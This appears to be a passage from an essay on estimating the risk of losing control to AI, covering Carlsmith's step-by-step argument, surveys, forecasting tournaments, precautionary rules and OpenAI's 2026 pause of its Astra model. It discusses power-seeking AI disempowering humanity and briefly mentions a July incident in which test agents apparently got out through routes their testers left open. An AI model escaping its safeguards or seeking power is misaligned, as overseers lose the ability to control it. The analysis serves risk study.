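| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability that each story fails is nine times the strong optimist's. Multiplying across the four stories makes the pessimist's probability of destruction 6,561 times the strong optimist's.

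Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strong optimist is too confident, because they find difficulties with every story. For example, oversight would have to work for thousands of years on many different systems. A risk of 0.1% a year accumulates to about 86% over 2,000 years.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the four stories are more closely connected than the moderate optimist's four 50% estimates suggest. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi supposes that this kind of oversight accounts for half of oversight's chance of success, so oversight has only a 25% chance of succeeding once alignment has failed. The chance of destruction then rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. He also argues that a ban on research is a crude kind of oversight, which is unavailable once the ban has failed. Including this raises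 the figure to 10.4%.

This correction is in the right direction, but its size is doubtful. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would always provide oversight, so oversight by aligned AI would be exactly as likely as alignment, at 50%. If that were only half of oversight's total chance, oversight would be certain to succeed. In a simpler case, where oversight works only through aligned AI, it adds no protection once alignment has failed, and the chance of destruction is 12.5%, twice the moderate optimist's figure.

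None of this makes the formula wrong, because it already uses the chance that oversight succeeds given that alignment has failed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also accept that the difficulties with alignment and oversight overlap, although they describe the challenges to the different stories as independent. But 50% is not a neutral starting point for every step, because a 50% chance of controlling hostile systems after every other protection has failed is an optimistic estimate that needs its own argument.

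Grossi points to a connection that is harder to build into the formula. Suppose an accident leads governments to ban AI research and funding dries up, but a powerful system eventually appears anyway. People may then be worse at overseeing it than if they had never tried a ban, because their methods are out of date. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. A single probability for "the ban fails" covers both a failed attempt and no attempt, though the later steps may have quite different probabilities in the two cases.

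### Routes the argument leaves out

An existential catastrophe could happen even if some of Carlsmith's premises are false. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total has to include the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, as with the correction for flawed arguments.

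For the loss-of-control claim, the routes the argument leaves out may matter more. If a gradual handover of decisions to AI had a 5% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, independent of the 5.4% chance from Carlsmith's route, the chance of losing control by at least one of the two routes would be about 10%. With ten independent routes at 5% each, it would be about 40%.

Possibility theory also rates a set of alternatives only as highly as the most possible one, so ten routes to disaster count for no more than the most possible of them. Someone who used the theory to judge AI risk would overlook both that each added step can make an argument weaker and that each added route can make disaster more likely.

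There may also be ways to survive that nobody has listed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest adding a fifth story to cover these, but Grossi replies that nobody can know what probability to give it. If the fifth story has a 50% chance of success, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the figure falls to 0.39%. Unknown routes to disaster would raise the figure.

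### Too many steps

People are often reluctant to call anything about the future nearly certain. If the right probability for each of six steps is 0.98, the conclusion has a probability of 0.89, but someone who feels safer saying 0.85 will get 0.38. In 1961, a cautious person could have split a Moon landing by 1970 into ten steps, given each a probability of 0.8, and concluded that it had an 11% chance. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

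Carlsmith tested whether the number of steps affected his answer by rewriting his six-step argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product is about 5%, as it was with six steps. He also rewrote the premises as reasons why things would go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. These tests are weak because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and, as he says, had got used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others.

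The same reluctance can exaggerate a risk. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for people to keep control of AI, and gives each a probability of 0.8. The chance of keeping control is then 26%, and the chance of losing it is 74%. An outcome tends to look unlikely when someone describes it as needing many steps, so a low product may partly reflect who wrote the list.

Using fewer steps is not a complete solution. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to a critic that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. For example, a traveller who feels she will make her connection may have forgotten that her first flight has to be on time, her bag has to arrive and the passport queue has to be short.

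### A spread of answers for each step

Carlsmith's method uses one number for each premise, although people disagree widely about most of them. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Bates asked about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents AGI and setting no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

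Bates then picked a random person's answer to each of the six questions, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results (the 5,000th root of their product) was about 1.6%. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 1 in 20 were 50% or higher.

The results bunch at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

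It doesn't follow that the risk is 1.6%. Suppose a drug harms 3 in 10 patients who carry a certain gene and 1 in 10,000 of those who don't, and half of all patients carry it. A patient who has not had the genetic test faces a risk of 15%, the ordinary average. The geometric mean is about 0.5%, and a doctor who quoted it would badly mislead the patient. The ordinary average of Bates's simulations should be close to 18.7%, because the average of a product of independent random draws equals the product of their averages. Bates accepts that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the finding that about half of the results were below 3%.

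That finding also needs care because each simulation could combine answers from six different people into a view that none of them held. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a rogue system to be hard to stop, and drawing the answers separately removes that connection. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated in this way.

The survey is more useful for finding where people disagree. On whether a misbehaving system would go on to disempower almost everyone, the average answer was 57% among all respondents and 76% among the 14 who called themselves experts. The two groups gave much closer answers on the other steps. A debate between them about incentives to build AI would therefore achieve little, while one about whether people could contain a rogue system might change some minds.

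### The conjunction problem in court

Multiplying probabilities creates a similar difficulty in law. To win a civil case, a claimant usually has to prove that each element of the claim is more likely than not. Suppose a cyclist has to show that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If each element has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, she has proved each one, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49, so she would lose if the court applied the same standard to the claim as a whole. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem.

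Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, trace the problem to applying the burden of proof to individual elements. They think courts do, and should, compare the two sides' explanations as wholes. If the cyclist's account of the crash is more plausible than the driver's, she wins, and the court doesn't have to multiply the probabilities of the elements.

Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, doubt that the problem is common enough to justify giving up probability, because the elements of a claim usually depend on each other. If a driver was careless, for example, the carelessness very probably caused the crash. With a probability of 0.7 for carelessness and 0.9 for causation given carelessness, the whole claim has a probability of 0.63. They also ask whether, on Pardo and Allen's view, two claims together can be more plausible than one of them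 alone. Without an answer, they say, nobody can tell whether comparing explanations avoids the problem. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that it does not, but thinks the problem does little harm to the accuracy of verdicts under either approach.

Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and probability in juridical proof*, shows that the dispute involves two separate choices. A court can judge a claim whole or element by element, and it can compare the claim with a rival or with a fixed threshold such as 0.5. Someone who uses probability can take either option in each choice, so they too can compare whole explanations. Di Bello is sympathetic to Pardo and Allen but thinks a well-formulated probabilistic theory can include many of their insights. This fits Dahlman's claim that every legal sense of "plausible" can be defined in terms of probability.

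### Comparing whole futures

Judging a future as a whole would help with some of the problems of multiplying the probabilities of each step. A person who imagines the whole course of events may notice that one failure makes the next more likely, and does not have to give six cautious answers in a row. But adding detail to a vivid story can make it seem more convincing, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

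Carlsmith's figures imply a probability for each of seven futures, one for each premise that could be the first to fail and one in which all six are true:

| What happens by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody can build such systems, or afford to | 35.0% |
| People can, but have no strong incentive to | 13.0% |
| They have the incentive, and safe systems are not much harder to build | 31.2% |
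| Safe systems are much harder to build, but unintended power-seeking never causes $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% |
| It does cause that much damage, but people keep power | 8.1% |
| People permanently lose power, but this is no catastrophe | 0.3% |
| People permanently lose power, and it is an existential catastrophe | 5.1% |

If someone only ranked these futures, catastrophe would come sixth out of seven, and it would still come sixth at 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. The top-ranked future probably won't happen, since Carlsmith gives it only 35%. It also ranks first partly because of how he divided the possibilities. If a reader split it into two equally likely futures, one where the science is too hard and one where the systems cost too much, each would have 17.5%, and the future in which safe systems are not much harder to build would rank first.

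Courts are less exposed to this difficulty because the two sides choose which stories to tell. In Pardo and Allen's example, the claimant's account has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has 0.2, and they would find for the claimant. The other 0.4 belongs to accounts that neither side has offered. A judge may tell the jury not to speculate about those, as Schwartz and Sober note, but anyone judging AI risk has to allow for them.

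Schwartz and Sober suggest a jury could first judge the claim as a whole and then use the elements as a check, since the whole cannot be more probable than any of them. Bates's survey allows a similar check for AI. Self-described experts put the chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe at 39% on average when asked directly, but their average answers to the six steps multiply to 30%. Part of that gap may come from averaging the answers before multiplying them. A person whose own two estimates differed this much could check whether the six steps leave out a route to catastrophe, or whether they had been too cautious to call one of the steps nearly certain.

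## Whether a ranking is enough to decide what to do

Suppose a government can pay to remove one of two hazards. Hazard A is more plausible than hazard B, but A would do 1 unit of harm and B would do 5. If A's probability is 0.10 and B's is 0.09, the expected loss is 0.10 from A and 0.45 from B, so the government should remove B. If B's probability is instead 0.0001, its expected loss is 0.0005 and the government should remove A. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a government that saw only the ranking could not tell which hazard to remove.

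Carlsmith's figures contain a reversal of this kind. He gave a probability of 8.1% to a future in which AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage but people keep power, and 5.1% to an existential catastrophe. The first is only 1.6 times as probable as the second, but the second would be far more than 1.6 times as bad. Someone who addressed these risks in order of plausibility would therefore deal with the smaller problem first.

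If both hazards cost the same to remove, the government should remove B first whenever it is more than a fifth as likely as A. To apply this rule, the government needs a rough idea of the ratio between the two probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. The ranking is enough only when the more plausible hazard is also at least as harmful.

### The price of a precaution

A cyclist who pays $10 a year to insure a $2,000 bicycle acts as if the chance of theft is more than 0.5%. In general, paying a cost c to remove a risk of losing L makes sense if the expected loss pL is greater than c, which means that

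$$p>\frac{c}{L}$$

A cyclist who turns the insurance down acts as if the chance is lower. (L has to measure how bad the loss would be, which may be more than the price. A courier who can't work without the bicycle might sensibly pay $40.)

For an AI catastrophe, L is so large that the threshold can be tiny. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would remove the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million. The threshold is then 1 in 800,000. The sceptical and concerned groups, with medians of 0.001 and 0.25, should both pay, so their 250-fold disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the precaution would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold for the probability of catastrophe rises to 1 in 800, or 0.00125. The concerned group should still pay, but the sceptics should not, because their median is slightly below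 the threshold.

Bayesians use this argument against people who want to withhold numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, still support some precautions and oppose others, and each choice puts the probability on one side of a threshold. But a single choice gives only an upper or a lower limit. A cyclist who buys the insurance at $10 and refuses it at $60 has put the chance of theft between 0.5% and 3%, and may have no more exact opinion. Some people's choices don't imply even a consistent range, because they insure whatever their neighbours insure. The argument shows that decisions have numerical implications, but not that everyone who makes them has a probability in mind.

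### Six heads or seven

A person can also get numbers from a ranking by adding events with known probabilities to it. The probability that a fair coin lands heads six times in a row is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and the probability of seven in a row is 1/128, or about 0.8%. Someone who finds the loss-of-control claim more likely than seven heads in a row but less likely than six has put its probability between about 0.8% and 1.6%.

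Comparing the claim with more events of known probability narrows the range for its own probability. Coin tosses can supply these events. For example, eight tosses of a fair coin have 256 equally likely outcomes, so the chance of getting one of any three chosen outcomes is 3/256, or about 1.2%. If each comparison halves the range, ten comparisons are enough to narrow it from 0–100% to about a tenth of a percentage point.

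Few decisions need many comparisons. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%, it's enough to judge the claim more likely than seven heads in a row (about 0.8%). These judgments may not be very reliable, though. Yudkowsky got incompatible results when he compared the Large Hadron Collider with an imaginary lottery machine, and most people have little feeling for the difference between 16 heads in a row and 20.

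### When an ordering fits a probability

The coin method assumes that a person's comparisons fit together as probabilities would. De Finetti proposed five conditions for this, which van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set out for a finite number of possible outcomes:

- A certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
- No event is less likely than an impossible one.
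- Of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other.
- If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
- Adding the same separate event to both sides of a comparison does not change it. If Monday is a likelier day for a delivery than Tuesday, then "Monday or Friday" is likelier than "Tuesday or Friday".

Every set of probabilities produces an ordering that meets these conditions. De Finetti conjectured the converse, that any ordering that meets them fits some set of probabilities. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this with an example that has only five outcomes.

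Suppose exactly one of five runners, a to e, will win a race, and a spectator makes four judgements:

| Less likely to include the winner | More likely to include the winner |
|---|---|
| c | a, b |
| b, d | a, c |
| a, e | b, c |
| a, b, c | d, e |

The spectator can rank all 32 possible groups of runners in a way that includes these judgements and meets all five conditions, but no probabilities fit the ranking. Each column contains a, b and c twice and d and e once, so the two columns must have the same total probability. But if every group on the left is less likely than the one beside it, the left column must have a smaller total.

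The spectator could easily miss the problem, because any three of the four judgements fit some probabilities. It could also cost them money. Suppose they hold four tickets, one for each group on the left, and each pays $1 if its group includes the winner. They should be willing to pay a cent to swap each ticket for one on the group beside it. After four swaps they have spent four cents, and their new tickets together pay as much as the old ones whoever wins.

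Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, which the logician Dana Scott later restated in a simpler form. Suppose events are paired up in two columns, each outcome belongs to as many events on the left as on the right, and no event on the left is ranked as more likely than its partner. Then each event must be ranked as equally likely as its partner. The spectator's judgements break this condition.

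This problem arises from comparing groups of hypotheses, so someone who only ranks single hypotheses never has it. Their difficulty is that too many probabilities fit their ranking. Someone who ranks the loss-of-control claim below its denial could give the claim any probability below 0.5. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) points out that even a complete ranking of every group fits a whole class of probabilities. In a race with three runners, for example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 put all the groups in the same order as 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 do.

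Long runs of coin tosses remove this slack. Wakker (1981), in *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures*, proved that a ranking of this kind always has a matching probability if it is "fine" and "tight". Roughly, a ranking is fine if, for any possible event, a person can divide all the possibilities into finitely many pieces that are no likelier than that event. It is tight if two events count as equally likely whenever a person could not use any piece, however small, to find a difference between them. Enough coin tosses make a ranking fine. The spectator therefore could not add the coins to their ranking without breaking one of the conditions, and would have to change their mind about at least one group of runners.

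### Refusing the comparison

A person may have no idea whether the loss-of-control claim is more or less likely than seven heads in a row. That breaks de Finetti's condition that people can compare any two events, but it is not obviously irrational. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives the example of two forecasts for 2025, that copper would cost more than £2 a pound and that nickel would cost more than £3. Konek had no opinion about how the two compared, so he was neither more confident of one than the other nor equally confident of both.

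Having no opinion about which of two events is more likely is different from thinking they are equally likely. Suppose someone thinks the claim is exactly as likely as a coin landing heads seven times in a row. They would then have to think six heads in a row, which is twice as likely as seven, is more likely than the claim. But someone who can't compare the claim with seven heads usually can't compare it with six either.

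Konek reports several defences of leaving such comparisons open. One is that sparse, unspecific evidence calls for an equally incomplete opinion. He quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who thinks that giving a precise credence in many such cases amounts to "pretending that you have lots and lots of information".

Incomplete rankings also have exact rules. *The Logic of Cardinality Comparison Without the Axiom of Choice* (2022) gives a complete list of them for people who compare events using a set of probabilities, as Arnborg and Sjödin suggested. Someone whose set for the loss-of-control claim runs from 0.001 to 0.25 can say that the claim is likelier than ten heads in a row and less likely than a single head, but can't compare it with six or seven heads in a row. *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2021) explains that adapting the rules for a complete ranking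 requires dropping the condition that all events are comparable and changing one other rule. Without the second change, the rules would miss some comparisons that follow from others.

These rules still limit which comparisons a person can refuse to make. In Konek's game show example, a player thinks a car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, but takes no view on whether "a or c" is more likely than "b or c". That is harmless if the player has not thought about it. If they still refuse to compare the two after someone points out that c adds the same amount to both sides, they are being inconsistent. Refusing the coin comparison is not inconsistent in this way, so I see no good argument that it is irrational.

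But the refusal doesn't postpone any decision. If a precaution is worth paying for only when the claim's probability is above 1%, someone whose set of probabilities runs from 0.1% to 25% can't use it to decide whether to take the precaution. The precaution will still either go ahead or not, so they need some other rule for choosing.

### Rules that need less than a probability

The least controversial rule is dominance. If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some cases, a person should choose it. This rule requires neither probabilities nor a ranking, but it works only if the choice doesn't affect what happens. A homeowner might argue that a burglar will either come or not, and that leaving the door unlocked saves effort in both cases. The argument fails because an unlocked door makes a burglary more likely.

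Dominance seldom settles questions about AI safety, because most precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI began to monitor its most capable models more closely in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the models would have behaved well anyway, that computing power was wasted, so closer monitoring does not dominate lighter monitoring.

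A ranking can settle some choices that dominance can't. Suppose one of three strains of flu will spread this winter, and a health service can buy one of two vaccines. The table gives the number of hospital stays, in thousands, that each vaccine would prevent:

| Strain, from most to least plausible | Vaccine X | Vaccine Y | X minus Y | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
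| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Neither vaccine dominates, but X is the better choice for any probabilities that fit the ranking, because the running total never falls below zero. If the strains have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and the differences between the vaccines are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the expected advantage of X is

$$(p_1-p_2)d_1+(p_2-p_3)(d_1+d_2)+p_3(d_1+d_2+d_3)$$

The ranking guarantees that p₁ − p₂, p₂ − p₃ and p₃ are not negative, and each is multiplied by a running total. If Y would prevent 9,000 stays under strain 3 instead of 4,000, the last running total is −4. X is then better if strain 3 is very unlikely, and Y is better if the strains are about equally likely. The two hazards at the start also fail this test, because their running total goes from 1 to −4.

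People can also look for a policy that does reasonably well on every hypothesis they take seriously. After the July break-in, for example, better isolation between tests and the internet would help if the agents had merely learned to take any route their testers left open, and would help, though perhaps less, if capable agents tend to escape whatever safeguards people use. This approach is sensible when such a policy exists and takes few resources. When it takes many, planners need a way to weigh them against the danger, and the usual ways of doing that without probabilities in effect use a probability anyway.

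Suppose again that a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss L if the danger is real. A planner who wants the best worst case takes the precaution whenever c is less than L, as would someone certain of the danger. Another planner wants to minimise their largest possible regret, the gap between the result they get and the best they could have had. Their regret is c if they take the precaution and there is no danger, and L − c if they do nothing and the danger is real. They therefore take the precaution whenever c is less than half of L, as would someone who gives the danger a probability of 0.5.

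Both planners would treat a flood and an alien landing alike if the costs and losses were the same. To avoid that, they need some way to exclude far-fetched dangers.

### Precaution above a threshold of plausibility

In a 2006 defence of the precautionary principle, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommended choosing the option with the least bad worst case only when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what that option secures, and face unacceptable outcomes from the other options. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic, which excludes an alien landing.

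The loss-of-control claim fits some of these conditions better than others. People lack reliable probabilities, and nearly everyone would find a permanent loss of control unacceptable. But if advanced AI could cure diseases, many people, especially those already ill, would care a great deal about what they would lose from a delay.

The philosopher Daniel Steel treats precaution as a family of rules, each specifying a type of harm, a level of evidence and a response. A rule might require, for example, that scientists know of a plausible mechanism for the harm. This approach is more flexible because a planner can demand less evidence for a cheap response than for an expensive one.

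A Bayesian will suspect that the required level of evidence amounts to a probability. If a regulator pays $1 million to prevent a $1 billion loss whenever the evidence reaches a certain level, it acts as if evidence at that level makes the loss at least 0.1% likely. A defender of the rule can correctly reply that a known mechanism doesn't correspond to any particular probability, but a rule based only on mechanism would require the same precautions for very different risks. For example, a large asteroid impact is about 365 times as likely next year as next Tuesday, though the mechanism is the same and equally well understood. To avoid treating such risks alike, the threshold would have to follow probability fairly closely.

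Precautions can also create catastrophic risks. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could push another asteroid onto one. Steel requires that a precautionary rule not forbid the response it recommends, which prevents people from applying the rule only to the danger they already fear. But if an impact and misuse of the spacecraft are both plausible enough to count, the rule forbids both building the spacecraft and not building it. To choose, people have to compare how likely and how bad the two dangers are, and a plausibility ranking may not be enough for that.

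### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI used a threshold of this kind on 7 August 2026, when it slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It gave no probability that Astra had those capabilities, or that they would lead to a disaster.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the rules behind the decision. The company looks for ways AI could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It calls a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway to the harm. It then describes a capability that would make that pathway possible, chooses test scores that suggest a model may have the capability, and decides in advance how to respond.

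A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company must then halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

After test results and expert opinion suggested that Astra might be at this level, OpenAI paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The July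 break-in, which did not involve Astra, was another reason for those measures, so the threshold doesn't explain all of them.

The threshold could prompt action without a probability because researchers can test whether a model breaks into a well-defended browser today, whereas nobody can test how likely a catastrophic cyberattack is over the next ten years. The framework also put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. If they could not show that Astra was below the threshold, the company would treat it with more caution.

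The decision still depends on judgements of likelihood. No test rules out a capability with complete certainty, so "cannot rule out" has to mean more than a nonzero chance. OpenAI's framework covers models with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, so someone has to decide how small a chance is too small to count. By the c/L argument, if the slowdown cost $500 million and the harm would have cost $200 billion, OpenAI acted as if slowing down lowered the chance of that harm by at least 0.25 percentage points. The reduction OpenAI expected could have been smaller, because it also had a reputation to protect.

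On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that the company planned to release it because the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers another model with the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A model that crosses the threshold therefore needs safeguards but can still be released.

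The decision to release a model depends on how much risk remains, which is much closer to the probability that the threshold avoided using. The framework sets no number for what counts as sufficient. OpenAI published some test results. In a set of attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of severe harm is lower than that because OpenAI has other safeguards that may catch such an attacker, but the refusal rate alone isn't enough to work out how much lower.

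Holding a model back has risks too. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model released in November to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Defenders can now fix flaws that might otherwise have stayed open until an attacker found them. But an attacker with the same model could find such flaws too. The risks of releasing the model and of holding it back both have a clear causal pathway, so both pass the framework's test for plausibility, and we can't use that test to tell which is greater.

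OpenAI has since proposed more rules of the same kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. Ideally these would be "safety cases" like those in aviation and nuclear power, which set out the evidence and arguments about a system's risks. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later, industry-wide proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Aviation regulators can define "sufficient" numerically, such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because engineers have long records of how parts fail. AI developers have no such records, so under either proposal someone would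 have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

### What to investigate and how much to pay

A ranking is usually enough to decide what to investigate next. Suppose investigators have three explanations for an incident, only one of which is right, and each takes a week to check. They will find the right one soonest, on average, if they start with the most plausible and work down. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this takes 1.7 weeks on average, compared with 2.3 weeks in the opposite order. The best order is the same for any probabilities that fit the ranking, and a mistake delays the answer by only a week or two.

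A ranking is enough to decide which explanation to check first only if they all take about as long to check. An explanation that is half as plausible as another but takes a day to check instead of a week should be checked first. If it is a hundredth as plausible, it should wait. Evidence grades can also help set research priorities, because they show where the existing studies are weakest.

A ranking is also enough to choose which of two equally harmful hazards to remove first if the costs are the same, and to make any choice that passes the running-total test. When the harms differ in size, many organisations use risk matrices, which sort hazards by categories of likelihood and severity. A ranking isn't enough to divide a budget. Someone who knows only that a loss of control over AI is more likely than a large asteroid impact can't tell whether to give the AI risk 60% of the money or 99%.

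A ranking of risks also can't show whether to delay a useful technology. Suppose a new AI system would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a government could delay it by a year to make it safer. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 80,000. That is slightly less likely than 16 heads in a row, so an official could decide by comparing the reduction in risk with that one chance. If the median figures of the sceptical and concerned groups were their probabilities of everyone dying, the sceptics should support the delay if it would remove more than 1/80 of the risk, and the concerned group should support it if it would remove more than 1/20,000.

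## What forecasting studies show about numbers, words and rankings

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published probabilities of catastrophe for 13 kinds of hazard. Some researchers had counted past events, some had adapted scientific models, and some had used abstract arguments about humanity's place in history. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an argument of that kind.

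Researchers who use models can still disagree widely. Two groups estimated the risk that experiments on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would fail to contain it, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues gave each method an informal rating. These are some of the results:

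| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Survey of opinions | medium | low | medium | low |
| Structured discussion among experts | medium to high | medium | low | medium |
| Extrapolation from past events | low | low | high | low |
| Adapting a large scientific model | high | high | very low | high |

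The best-rated method works for hazards that scientists already model in detail, such as climate change and asteroids. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended more structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a question, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

Careful questioning can change what experts are willing to estimate. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. Most came to a reasonable consensus. One still called it impossible, but now argued that public health services would always stop the disease in time.

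### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest structured discussion of these risks, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions that resolve within months, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other hazards. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers.

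Three months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to such questions. Forecasters wait too long to find out whether they were right, and early events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted this best got the highest scores. This gives people a reason to think carefully about the question, but if the group has a blind spot, the method rewards people for sharing it.

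A catastrophe, in the tournament, meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median estimates for each hazard beside those in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020):

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
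|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

(The figures for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament. Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction.)

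The superforecasters' median estimates for the separate hazards add up to about 0.47% for extinction, less than half the 1% they gave for all causes together. Medians need not add up exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many superforecasters either had other dangers in mind or gave inconsistent answers.

### Whether the two groups rank the hazards alike

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI:

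| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists, while those for all causes come from experts of every kind. But someone who held both of the experts' figures for catastrophe and thought the hazards were independent would give everything except AI a combined chance of about 9%, so no other hazard could match AI's 12%. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, at nearly twice their figure for AI. The two groups therefore probably disagree about which hazard is most likely to cause a catastrophe, as well as how likely a catastrophe is.

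The specialists and superforecasters probably agree that AI is the most likely cause of extinction. For the specialists, the same calculation leaves about 3% for all other hazards combined, so AI would rank first unless one other hazard accounted for nearly all of that. The superforecasters also rank AI first, although their probability for it is an eighth of the specialists'. This supports the idea that people can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about the numbers, but only for first place.

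AI comes second in the superforecasters' order for catastrophe but first for extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* offers a likely explanation, which is that people on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, while an AI system might deliberately hunt down survivors. Anyone who ranks AI against nuclear weapons therefore has to say how much harm they mean.

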